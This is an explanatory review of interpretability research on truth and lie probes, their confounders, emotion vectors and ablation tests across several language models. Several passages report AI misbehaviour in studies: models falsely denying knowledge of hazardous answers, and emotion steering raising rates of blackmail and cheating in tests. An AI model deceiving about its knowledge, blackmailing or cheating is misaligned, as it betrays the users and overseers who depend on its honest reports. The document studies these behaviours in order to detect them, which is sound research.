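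Shared-persona prefill leaves style uncontrolled. The true answer to the Moon question is in the assistant's sober prose ("The overwhelming evidence and expert consensus") and the false one is in the theorist's voice, so a probe for expository style could rank them correctly. This is less of a concern for the probes trained on simple facts, because their true and false examples have the same style. It is even less of a concern in the three confounder datasets, where the paired answers differ only in a word, a number or brackets. A fuller test, which von Klinski and colleagues did not run, would add true answers in the character's voice and false ones in plain prose.

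### Forced-opposite questions

The most successful probe in the table is von Klinski and colleagues' own. They started with affirmative and negated statements in chat format and added a third kind of training example. In one such example, the system prompt contains an instruction always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The probe is trained on both possible answers, with "Yes" labelled as true because it is correct, even though it disobeys the prompt. In these examples, the model gives the false answer more than 99% of the probability it divides between the two.

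To see why this helps, suppose truth moves an activation by ±1 along one coordinate and compliance moves it by ±k along another. True answers are compliant in the ordinary statements, which make up two thirds of the data, and noncompliant in the forced-opposite third. The second coordinate averages k/3 for true examples and −k/3 for false ones, so the difference of means is (2, 2k/3). Along this direction, a true but noncompliant answer, at (1, −k), scores 2 − 2k²/3, and a false but compliant one scores the negative of that. The probe ranks them correctly only if k² is less than 3, so compliance must move the activation less than about 1.7 times as far as truth does.

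Logistic regression depends less on this ratio when its penalty is weak enough. Von Klinski and colleagues used logistic regression, and a one-third share of forced-opposite examples was apparently enough.

They also trained a version on only cities and Spanish words, the same topics as the chat-format probe in the second row. Adding forced-opposite questions on those topics raised the AUROC from 0.885 to 0.975 after the shared character prompt, and from 0.105 to 1.000 when truth opposed compliance. The gain on Llama's character data was modest because reading the end-of-turn token had already helped a lot. On Gemma 4, the chat-format probe had an AUROC of only 0.215 after the shared character prompt, while the full new probe had 0.988.

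The perfect confounder scores are partly by design, because Von Klinski and colleagues trained and tested the probe on data in which truth opposes likelihood and compliance. They say the result is not very surprising. The transfer from training on "always answer No" to a rule about brackets is still informative. The persona-belief score is better evidence, because no training example gives a character a private false belief.

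There are probably other confounders that nobody has identified. On Gemma 4, the probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder datasets but 0.171 after the shared character prompt, so passing the three tests is not enough to show that a probe detects truth. The new probe passed the shared-prompt test too, but it might still rely on a property that goes along with truth in both its training data and these tests.

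### Why fictional characters are hardest

The new probe did worst on a fictional character in every model, both with separate prompts and with a shared one. After the shared prompt on Llama, it scored 0.892 for the wizard and 0.894 for a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation, compared with 1.000 for the conspiracy theorist. On Gemma 3, it scored 0.693 for the wizard.

Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models were trained on so much text about these internally consistent worlds that facts about them have become entangled with facts about the real one. This fits Ying and colleagues' finding that truth directions transfer to statements about stories. If the direction also responds to truth within a story, "a winged horse is a living animal" should score fairly high in the context of *Harry Potter*.

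Not all of the fictional characters were difficult for the probe. On Llama, it scored 0.997 for a Nazi governor in a world where Germany won the war, and 0.985 for a patriot from Wakanda, the fictional country in *Black Panther*. How difficult a character is may depend on how familiar its world is, or on how naturally a question can be about that world instead of ours.

### Correct answers that the model rejects

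Von Klinski and colleagues used only questions that the assistant gets right, so their data cannot show whether a probe tracks the facts or the model's own judgement. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, focused on cases where the two conflict, using four models with up to 14 billion parameters.

Each model answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors several times. Lu kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, then asked the model in a separate turn whether it believed each answer was correct. The analysis used only confident verdicts, which gave four groups:

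| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A | B |
| Wrong | C | D |

A and D do not help to distinguish correctness from the model's judgement, but B and C do, because correctness and judgement predict opposite rankings for them. Lu took the difference between average activations for correct and wrong answers in one subject and used this direction to rank B against C in the other. In all eight tests, it tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct ones that it rejected, with AUROCs between 0.567 and 0.874, even though the training labels recorded only correctness.

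To separate the two influences, Lu defined two further directions from the average activations of the four groups:

judgement = ½ [(A − B) + (C − D)]

correctness = ½ [(A − C) + (B − D)]

The judgement direction compares endorsed with rejected answers, giving correct and wrong answers equal weight. The correctness direction compares correct with wrong answers, giving endorsed and rejected answers equal weight. Their sum is A − D, the contrast a researcher would get by training only on the easy cases, which are endorsed correct answers (A) and rejected wrong answers (D).

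Across subjects, the judgement direction predicted the model's verdicts with AUROCs between 0.572 and 0.928. The correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs between 0.167 and 0.441, worse than chance in all eight tests. Verdict and correctness are exact opposites in groups B and C, so even the direction meant to isolate correctness ranked these answers more by the model's verdict than by their correctness. Within a single subject, the correctness direction beat chance in only one of eight tests. Lu found the same pattern when applying the two directions to exam questions and to TruthfulQA.

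This is a serious failure for a fact-checker but closer to what one wants from a lie detector, because a lie is a statement that conflicts with the model's own assessment. But Lu's measure of that assessment may reflect familiarity, fluency or commitment to an earlier answer. The cases are also unusual by design, since the model had to give inconsistent answers and then judge them confidently. They don't show how often a correctness probe goes wrong in ordinary use.

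### Lies and honest answers in the same words

Another way to remove a confounder is to hold it constant. *The Geometry of Lies* does this for wording, using a benchmark in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, while most of the honest answers are not. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

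Some honest replies also deny knowing the answer, because the model really can't answer the question. Restricting the test to replies that consist exactly of "I do not know the answer." leaves 78 lies and 112 honest replies. On these, three directions computed from honest and deceptive characters scored between 0.712 and 0.721. These scores don't clearly beat chance, since the top 2.5% of 1,000 random directions scored at least 0.733.

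A direction based on knowledge did better. The experimenters computed it by giving the model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denials after each question, so the replies could not separate the groups. The resulting direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies. In Mistral it scored 0.840, above the threshold of 0.755 for random directions. It passed narrowly in Qwen and failed in Gemma, where the test contained just 34 lies. One of the character-based directions also passed in Mistral, so these directions don't always fail.

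Even when the reply is the same, the questions before it differ. A classifier given only the text could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time, so the direction may partly detect what kind of question the model was given.

### A checklist for a probe test

These experiments, and a few more from 2026, suggest some rules for anyone who wants to know what a probe measures.

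1. List the labels that could stand in for truth in the training data, and measure how often each agrees with it. If a label agrees on a share p of trials and the test needs n trials where it disagrees, the experiment needs about n / (1 − p) trials. For n = 25, that is 100 trials when p is 0.75 and 2,500 when p is 0.99. When p is 1, no number of trials is enough.

2. Score the probe against the competing labels at the same token. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines probes that seem to find a model's final answer partway through its written reasoning. Such a probe may only be detecting that the model is about to mention the answer. The paper recommends testing for the coming mention at the same position and showing that the signal for the final answer survives.

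3. Use control labels that preserve the confounder. Ordinary shuffling breaks the link between the label and everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) instead shuffles labels only among activations from the same position in the reasoning, so that a probe which had merely learned the position would do equally well on the shuffled labels. The same idea works for style. Suppose 90% of true statements and 10% of false ones are in plain prose. A probe that detects only style has an AUROC of 0.90, and shuffling the labels within each style leaves it at 0.90. A perfect truth probe has an AUROC of 1 on the real labels, so the difference of 0.10 is evidence of something beyond style.

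4. Compare the probe with random directions as well as with 0.5. On the full set of hazardous questions, random directions in the middle layer of Llama reached 0.926 at the 97.5th percentile, presumably because denials differ from other replies along so many directions.

5. Compare it with the model's own confidence. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) takes the half of the items on which a model is most confident and subtracts the AUROC of its stated confidence from the probe's. On TruthfulQA, where 39% of the confident answers were wrong, the median advantage of the probe was 0.18 or 0.30, depending on how the experimenters fitted it. On film reviews it was as low as 0.008, because confidence was already a good guide and left little for a probe to add.

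6. Choose the layer before looking at the hard cases. Mallen and colleagues take the earliest layer where the probe's advantage over chance on ordinary test data is at least 95% of its maximum. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.98, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.956. This favours the middle layers, where probes are less likely to follow the coming output.

7. Hold out whole wordings as well as individual examples. In one of Jayabahu's tests, a probe for the deceptive instruction transferred almost perfectly to three new wordings at layer 16 but had an AUROC of 0.501 on one that contained no words such as "false" or "wrong". By layer 24, its AUROC on that wording was 0.991.

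8. Report the model's behaviour separately for each true answer. An overall lying rate of 50% can come from a model that lies half the time or from one that always gives the same answer.

9. Do not treat a probe that fails to train as evidence that the information is missing. The optimisation may have failed, or the property may not be linearly decodable at that token.

10. If the probe is to serve as an alarm, fix its threshold in advance and count the lies it catches. In *The Geometry of Lies*, a supervised probe ranked the false denials of knowledge with an AUROC of 0.936. At a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, it caught none of the 139 lies.

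## Do emotion directions show the model's state or the emotion in the text?

Researchers can check a truth probe against the facts, but they have no comparable check for a direction meant to show a model's emotional state, because nobody knows independently whether the model has one. The labels used to find the direction come from texts in which someone other than the model is happy, angry or afraid. If the fear direction is strongly active while a chatbot writes its reply, it could reflect a character's emotion, the user's mood, the tone of the next sentence or some condition of the model itself.

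Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, traces the search for emotion directions to psychological studies of the 1950s, which found that people's judgements of word meanings varied mainly in how positive and how active the words seemed. In 2023, Tigges and colleagues found a direction in language models' activations that separates positive from negative sentiment. Changing the activations along this direction changed the models' output, and some of the sentiment signal appeared at neutral tokens such as punctuation and names.

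In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied 171 emotion directions rather than a single one. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

### From stories to vectors

Sonnet 4.5 first wrote 12 short stories for every combination of 171 emotion words and 100 topics, about 205,000 in all. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, and asked for actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and thoughts instead. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged each story's activations from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be clear. For each emotion they computed

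d = μ(emotion) − μ(all emotions)

This is a difference of means that compares each emotion with the others. Topics largely cancel out because every topic occurs equally often with every emotion.

The next step removes variation that has nothing to do with emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues without any emotional content and found the principal components that explained half the variance in the activations on them. If the columns of U are these components, the cleaned emotion vector is

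v = d − UUᵀd

Suppose each activation has two numbers, the neutral dialogues vary only in the first, and d is (3, 4). Cleaning changes d to (0, 4). A neutral text at (2, 0) scores 2 × 3 = 6 along the original direction but 0 along the cleaned one.

Cleaning the vectors with neutral text cannot remove a confounder that the neutral text lacks. The story prompt encourages writers to show fear through racing hearts and sweating palms, which rarely appear in neutral dialogues about topics such as spreadsheets. Hollowell repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, using new stories by Sonnet 4.5, and looked at the 20 passages of ordinary text that scored highest on each of 16 fear-related vectors. The strongest tokens in these 320 cases came from only 72 different places in the text. He describes the 16 vectors as behaving like "a single racing-heart detector".

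### Words, danger or fear?

A story written without the word "afraid" can still contain other words associated with fear. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how much a story's vocabulary alone reveals about its emotion. He used 709 stories about 12 emotions, which another model had written under the same prompt, and replaced each word with a static word vector. This is a list of numbers based on which words tend to occur together, and it stays the same for a given word in every sentence. He then averaged the vectors in each story, which discards word order.

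Directions computed from these averages distinguished each emotion from the other eleven with a mean AUROC between 0.84 and 0.88 on new topics. Even the static vector of the emotion's name, which uses no stories, scored between 0.75 and 0.80. Decoding emotions from stories is therefore weak evidence that a model represents anything beyond associations between words. Sofroniew and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism, since they expected a simple embedding model to show a similar arrangement of emotions.

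Better evidence comes from prompts in which the words barely change. A user reported taking some number of milligrams of Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers measured the emotion scores at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" score increased and the "calm" score decreased.

In a related prompt, the user feels great, has no pain left and asks for help getting more Tylenol. The two versions differ only in the first digit of the dose, which is 1,000 or 8,000 mg. Early layers showed no systematic difference between them. In later layers, "terrified" scored higher for the larger dose, especially at the colon before the reply. Averaging static word vectors is not a proper test of this explanation, as Barenholtz acknowledges. The user's mood does not explain the result either, because the user is cheerful in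 both versions.

The Tylenol test shows that the scores depend on what the number means in context, but the vector might still represent danger rather than fear. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a fear vector while a model processed an image of a face shifted its judgement from "safe" towards "dangerous". A prompt in which a user is terrified of a harmless dose would help to separate the two.

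### Whose emotion is it?

A distressed user usually gets a sympathetic reply, so the emotions of the two speakers are often similar. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight user messages for which the emotion of the reply should differ from the user's. For example, one user is nervous about AI, and another is pleased with a risky investment. The emotion scores at the full stop near the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with those at the colon before the reply. The "loving" score rose at the colon for all eight messages.

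The researchers then let the model write 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the emotion scores over them. These averages had a correlation of 0.87 with the scores at the colon and 0.59 with those at the end of the user's message. The colon therefore seems to carry information about the coming reply that was not yet present at the end of the user's message.

Part of that advantage might come from features common to all the Assistant's replies. If "loving" always scores high and "angry" always scores low on the Assistant's tokens, scores at the colon and in the reply will correlate even if the model has not prepared anything specific to the message. The reply's "emotion" is also measured with the same vectors rather than judged by a reader.

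*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) offers some support from a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Alignment with the user's emotion was lower in the reply than in the user's message in 77% of examples, especially for "angry" and "furious". A good reply to a furious user is seldom furious, so we would expect this drop if the activations in the reply follow the reply's own tone.

The scores also depend on who is under discussion. In 16 prompts, Sofroniew and colleagues described two people with different emotions and then referred to them again. When a pronoun referred to the calm person, for instance, the "calm" score was low in early layers and rose in later ones, while the score for the other person's emotion stayed low. A high score during the Assistant's turn can reflect the emotion of a character in a story. The "guilty" vector was active throughout a monologue that the model wrote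 for a fictional AI with goals of its own.

### The present speaker and the other speaker

To look for directions specific to the Assistant, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which the human and the AI had independently chosen emotions. They computed four sets of vectors, for each party's emotion on its own turns and on the other party's turns. The vectors fell into two groups:

| | During the human's turn | During the Assistant's turn |
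|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

Vectors with the same label in the table were very similar. The present-speaker vectors were nearly perpendicular to the other-speaker vectors, and the story vectors were closer to the present-speaker vectors. When the researchers changed the names to "Person 1" and "Person 2", they got nearly the same vectors, so neither group was specific to the Assistant.

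The two groups of vectors also steered the model differently. After the greeting "Hi, Claude", adding the present-speaker vector for "afraid" produced a plea for help, while adding the other-speaker vector produced "You're safe." The other-speaker vector for "angry" led to an apology, and its closest present-speaker vectors were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities between 0.33 and 0.36. An other-speaker vector may therefore combine the other person's emotion with the reaction it calls for.

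These results make it less likely that the model has a direction reserved for the Assistant's own feelings, although Sofroniew and colleagues do not rule one out. Hollowell found emotion vectors in a base model, so they do not require an Assistant. Post-training appears mainly to change how active they are. In Claude, it raised the scores for "brooding" and "gloomy" at the colon before the reply and lowered those for "playful" and "enthusiastic". However, Sofroniew and colleagues made this comparison by applying the finished model's vectors to the base model, which assumes that the directions mean the same thing in both.

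### The search for a lasting state

People who receive terrible news usually remain sad while they discuss something else. If a model had a similarly lasting emotional state, a probe should be able to find it even on tokens where the emotion has no bearing on the next words. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker privately had. A preamble always stated the emotion, but what the speaker did next varied. They tested the probe on a held-out 10% of the data, where chance accuracy was 6.7%.

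| What the speaker does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind another emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story with a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses somebody else's emotion | 82.6% |

In every scenario in the table except the neutral topic, a language model wrote the speaker's words from a prompt that named the private emotion. Hints of that emotion may have leaked into the wording, so these results don't establish that the model keeps track of unexpressed emotions. For the neutral topic, the researchers added preambles to existing dialogues, and accuracy was 38.6%, about half that of the other scenarios but still well above chance. This may reflect information that attention had copied from the preamble, much as a probe can recover a secret bit stated in the prompt.

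The researchers then ran the probe on a large collection of natural documents. Scores were very low overall, and the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably overfitted, learning peculiarities of its training dialogues instead of a general signal for emotion.

Whether a vector's highest-scoring passages contain the emotion is a demanding test, and ordinary emotion vectors don't pass it cleanly either. In Gemma, Hollowell found that most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content, and both sets included a patent for a combustion engine. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the highest-scoring token was a number, punctuation mark, space or function word. Many of the numbers were part of an anonymised name, as in "NAME_1 was overjoyed", so the vector had scored an emotional passage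 highly even though its peak was on an uninformative token.

Hollowell's vectors did better on average scores. Each vector's average on its own stories was at least 1.01 standard deviations above its average on natural text, and the median difference was 2.08. He had computed the vectors from those same stories, so this result is not an independent test of their meaning. It does suggest that the lasting-state probe's failure involved more than a few odd top passages.

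Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model might still represent a lasting state nonlinearly, or keep the relevant information in its attention keys and values, which are numbers computed for each token that the model uses at later tokens to retrieve information from it. If the keys and values contain information about a user's bereavement, the model can retrieve it when it is relevant without representing sadness at every token in between.

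The researchers also studied dialogues in which a speaker hides an emotion. In one, Cameron is desperate after being passed over for promotion, but calmly praises the colleague who got the job. Vectors computed from such dialogues were most active on phrases such as "I am not angry" in contexts where anger would be understandable. When the researchers added the vector for hidden fear to the model's activations, the model wrote a reply in which a man whose creditor had threatened to kill him said, "I'm not afraid." They call these emotion deflection vectors because the vectors seem to represent the denial of an emotion that the context suggests.

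The deflection vector for anger was active when the Assistant replied calmly to insults, but not when a user described an injustice done to others. The first result does not show that the Assistant was suppressing anger, because the vector responds to text in which anger is implied but not expressed, and so would be active either way.

### Steering the model's preferences

To test whether the emotion vectors affect the model, Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, such as explaining science in simple terms and defrauding elderly people. From its choices, they computed an Elo score for each activity, which rises when the model prefers that activity to another. Activities with higher Elo scores tended to activate the "blissful" vector more (r = 0.71) and the "hostile" vector less (r = −0.74).

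They then added emotion vectors to the tokens that named half of the activities and had the model choose again. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had an even chance of being chosen over another would win about 77% of the time after the "blissful" increase and 15% after the "hostile" decrease. Across 35 emotions, a vector's effect on preference correlated at 0.85 with how well its activation had predicted preference before steering.

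The "blissful" and "hostile" directions predicted preferences about equally well across layers, but steering with them had a strong effect only in the middle layers. The model apparently uses these directions at only some of the layers where a probe can detect them.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because strong steering can make the model misread an option. The researchers asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people while they added the "blissful" vector. At a strength of 0.1, the model refused. At 0.3, it described the fraud as "a delightful and heartwarming activity", and at 0.5 it wrote about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. The preference experiment also used a strength of 0.5, so some of the 212 points may come from the model misreading the options rather than responding more positively to the same options.

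Steering also affected statements about other people more directly than statements about the model. With the "angry" vector added, the model completed "He feels" with "angry", but "I feel" with a remark about functioning properly. Across many emotions, steering raised the probability of the matching word after "I feel", but also that of other emotion words. The model's descriptions of its own feelings do not simply reflect these vectors.

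Adding the vector for "desperate", or subtracting the one for "calm", also made the model more likely to blackmail or cheat in tests, sometimes without any emotional language in its reasoning.

### How a prediction can drive behaviour

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that emotion vectors track the emotion relevant to the current and upcoming text. Steering with these vectors can also make a reply calmer. This may seem to conflict with their conclusion, since a direction that only predicts a calm reply would not seem able to produce one.

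A language model's predictions do affect its own replies, because software draws each new token from the probabilities that the model assigns. Suppose that a reply can begin either with reassurance or with alarm, and that a single score s determines the probability of alarm:

p(alarm) = σ(2s)

A score s of 1 gives an 88% probability of alarm, and a score of −1 gives 12%. A researcher can predict the reply by reading s, and can change the probability from 88% to 12% by subtracting 2 from a score of 1. The score predicts the reply because it is part of the computation that produces it.

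Changing the score at a token in the user's message cannot alter what the user wrote, but attention can carry the changed activation to later tokens. This is how steering on the name of an activity can affect a choice the model makes several tokens later.

The same process can make an emotion last through a long reply without a separate emotional state. An alarmed first sentence becomes part of the context and makes another alarmed sentence more likely, and the model computes the relevant emotion again at each token. On the Assistant's turn, an emotion score can therefore describe both a temporary state of the computation and the text it is about to produce. Whether the score also describes the character who is speaking depends on the text. For example, when a model writes a villain's speech, the prompt might attribute the anger to the villain and not to the Assistant.

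### Emotion vectors in other models

Several studies have looked for valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is), the two dimensions psychologists often use to organise emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the first two principal components of their vectors with human ratings of 45 emotions. Hollowell followed the same procedure in Gemma. *Gemotions*, a self-published replication, used Gemma 4 31B and stories by a Gemini model. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, instead trained classifiers on Reddit comments to tell pairs of emotions apart and used their accuracy as a measure of the distance between the emotions.

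| Study | Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | r = 0.81 | r = 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B, base | r = 0.72 | r = 0.67, but only with all 171 emotions and in late layers |
| *Gemotions* | Gemma 4 31B | Main component at all 11 layers tested | Second component separates spiteful from serene emotions |
| Choi and Weber | Gemma 2 9B | Map of both dimensions fits human ratings at 36 of 42 layers | Same map |
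| Choi and Weber | Mistral 7B | Map fits at 17 of 32 layers | Same map |

Valence replicates well, and arousal less well. Hollowell's correlation for arousal is slightly higher than the original, but he does not count arousal as replicated because the correlation was not stable across layers and sets of emotions.

Much of the valence structure comes from the words themselves. In Gemma's token embeddings, which represent each token before the first layer runs, Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings of valence but only 0.18 with ratings of arousal. The embeddings for "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of 0.96. The network's layers apparently add more to the representation of arousal than of valence.

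The studies seem to disagree about how early emotions become separable. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) reported that a linear probe could separate six emotions perfectly at layer 0, the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. But in Choi and Weber's experiments, the classifiers for Mistral's early layers were not far above chance.

The difference probably comes more from the method than from the models. Wang and colleagues gave the model each scenario six times, each time instructing it to express a different emotion, and then subtracted the scenario's average activation. If two scenarios have activations of 5 and 9, and the instructions shift each by +0.01 or −0.01, the raw activations group by scenario. After the subtraction, only the shifts remain, and a probe can separate them perfectly.

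Without the subtraction, the activations at the last token overlapped at layer 0, and distinct groups appeared only from layer 9. The first layer's attention can also bring information about the instruction to the last token. So the perfect score may show only that the requested emotion can be decoded, well before the model has computed how to express it. But when Wang and colleagues removed the instruction and added the later layers' vectors at layers 11 to 20, the model expressed the intended emotion in 91.22% of new examples.

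Emotion vectors can depend more on the texts or images used to compute them than on the model. Xing and colleagues computed vectors for six emotions in three vision-language models, using stories, photographs of faces and synthetic images. They compared sets of vectors by measuring how similar the relationships among the six emotions were. The median similarity was 0.95 for different models with the same source material, and 0.66 for the same model with different source material. In one collection of faces, disgust was closer to happiness and fear was closer to anger than in the others.

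The arrangement of emotion vectors depends heavily on how the chosen material depicts emotion, which is a reason not to treat it as showing the model's inner life. Hollowell's replication also used stories by Claude, so its results may agree with the original partly because Claude wrote both sets of stories.

Emotion vectors can be useful for steering even when they differ between sources. In Xing and colleagues' experiments, text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31, but they had similar effects on how a model interpreted faces. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behaviour in models with as few as 124 million parameters. Some effects are small, however. In *Gemotions*, blackmail rates ranged from 82% to 91% under steering, compared with 86% without it. With 100 trials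 per condition, a difference of that size could be chance.

### Functional emotions and felt experience

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion, and that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. The steering results support the claim that the model has functional emotions in this limited sense, at least for some emotions and behaviours. The researchers say they do not address whether the model has any subjective experience.

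Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, whose understanding of a character's feelings affects the performance. The comparison helps explain the model's behaviour but leaves open whether the model feels anything, and human actors have feelings of their own before they take on a part. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly argues that the current evidence "concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions".

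The lack of a detectable lasting state is also weak evidence about experience. Human emotions usually persist, but Sofroniew and colleagues note that it may not make sense to expect this of a system that can retrieve earlier information when needed.

A stronger reason for caution is that the model uses the same vectors for every speaker. The "afraid" vector can be active when the model reads about a frightened stranger, writes dialogue for a frightened character or is about to warn someone about an overdose. If this activation were enough to show that the model felt fear, the model would have to feel fear in all of these cases, even when the text attributes the fear to someone else.

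## Does the model's answer depend on what the probe reads?

Adding an emotion vector to a model's activations changes its replies, and adding Marks and Tegmark's truth direction makes a model label false statements "TRUE". These results show that a model responds when researchers push its activations along a direction, sometimes beyond their usual range. But the model may not rely on that direction without the intervention. Researchers usually test whether it does with ablation, which removes the direction while the model runs. *SteeringControl* (2025), an evaluation of steering methods, lists addition and ablation among the basic operations for changing a model's behaviour.

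### Removing a direction

Let u be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. An activation's score along it is h · u, and ablation subtracts that amount of u:

h ← h − (h · u)u

If h is (5, 5) and u is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 3 + 4 = 7. Subtracting 7u, or (4.2, 5.6), leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The part of h at right angles to u stays the same. Removing the u component from every activation in this way gives them all a score of 0, so the score carries no information for later layers.

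Applying the formula once per direction removes all the directions only if they are perpendicular. For example, removing (1, 0) from the activation (1, 2) leaves (0, 2). Removing (0.6, 0.8) from that gives (−0.96, 0.72), which has a component along (1, 0) again. Researchers avoid this by first replacing the directions with perpendicular ones that span the same space.

If the answer changes after an ablation, the model may have been using the direction, or the ablation may have disrupted the model more generally. For instance, if scores along the direction normally lie between 8 and 12, setting the score to 0 creates an activation that ordinary text never produces. Researchers can reduce this problem by setting the score to its average instead, and they can check whether removing a random direction has as large an effect.

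### When the answer stays the same

If the answer survives the ablation, the simplest explanation is that the model doesn't use the direction. This is possible even when the probe's score and the answer rise and fall together, because both may depend on something else. Suppose a persona changes two numbers in an activation, a truth score t and a separate persona signal r. Later layers then compute the log-odds that the model will call a certain false statement true:

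log-odds = 0.5t + 2r − 2

| | t | r | Log-odds | Log-odds with t removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | −1 | 0 | −2.5 | −2 |
| Persona | 0.5 | 3 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Effect of the persona | | | 6.75 | 6 |

The persona changes the model's answer from a fairly confident "false" to a confident "true". It also raises t, so a probe that measures t predicts both answers correctly. But removing t reduces the persona's effect by only 11%, from 6.75 to 6, because the rest of the effect comes through r.

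The model may also have a second copy of the information. Suppose the two copies, t₁ and t₂, are both +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the model answers "true" whenever their sum is positive. Removing either copy changes none of the answers, but after removing both, the answers no longer depend on whether the statement is true. A researcher who tested the copies one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model used neither.

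The difference of means gives some protection against this mistake. For these activations it is (2, 2), so removing that direction removes both copies. More generally, removing the difference of means makes the average activations of the true and false training statements identical. This doesn't help if the other copy is at a different token, or if it varies only on kinds of statement missing from the training data. Attention can also bring the information back at a later layer from a token that the researchers did not ablate. Researchers can check for remaining information by fitting a new probe after the ablation. If the new probe can still separate true from false statements, the model could be using that information.

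The forum post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* suggests that there can be hundreds of alternative directions. It reports finding perpendicular vectors that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model with 2,048 numbers in each activation, respond with code to prompts unrelated to programming. Blocking one of these vectors would leave the rest. However, the model may not use all of them, or any of them, when it writes code normally.

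### The scholar of 1500

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, applied ablation to role-play. He asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to adopt the persona of a European scholar in 1500, then had them judge falsehoods that people believed at the time. The models called 41% to 89% of these falsehoods true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The probes' truth scores also moved towards "true".

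Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. If the persona had raised the share of accepted falsehoods from 5% to 65%, for example, a 13% reduction would bring that share down to about 57%. Ghosh also tried a truth probe at the position where the model produces its answer. Its scores had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, enough to predict 67% to 88% of their variation, but in the ablation this direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

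Ghosh concludes that the persona must change the answer through some other feature at the answer position. He reports similar results when the models wrote whole sentences and when they were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The source is a short forum post, and he says he is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism. He tested only linear probes.

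The main alternative explanation is that a second copy of the truth signal could have reached the answer along a direction that the ablation missed. The answer would then still depend on truth, but not on the part that the probes measured. Ghosh's test at the answer position makes it less likely that he looked too early in the text, but it doesn't rule out another direction there.

These results need not contradict Marks and Tegmark's. Their models were classifying isolated statements as true or false, without a persona, and may well have used a truth direction to do so. A persona could then override that classification through a different mechanism, as r does in the example.

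In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, the more training raised a statement's truth score, the more likely the model was to defend the statement when challenged. The persona might be changing the score and the defence separately, so this correlation doesn't establish that the model defends the statement because it has come to represent it as true. Ghosh's ablations found a very small causal contribution despite a much stronger correlation.

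A lie detector doesn't need to measure what causes the model's answer, but its score must stay low when the model gives a false answer. In Ghosh's experiment, the score moved towards "true" along with the answer, so a detector based on it would be less likely to catch the falsehood.

### Can a probe do better than the model's own answer?

If a model's activations contain information about truth that the model doesn't use in its answers, a probe should often be right when the model is wrong. Researchers can therefore look for unused information by comparing the probe's predictions with the model's answers, without intervening on the model.

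*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear probe trained on activations and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's text output did, especially for less common statistics. This held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including a reasoning model. Labelled examples can help a probe correct a systematic error, such as a tendency to guess too high, even if the activations contain no knowledge missing from the text output. That explanation is less convincing for the paper's other finding, that a probe trained on other statistics could also beat the text output on a statistic for which it had no labels.

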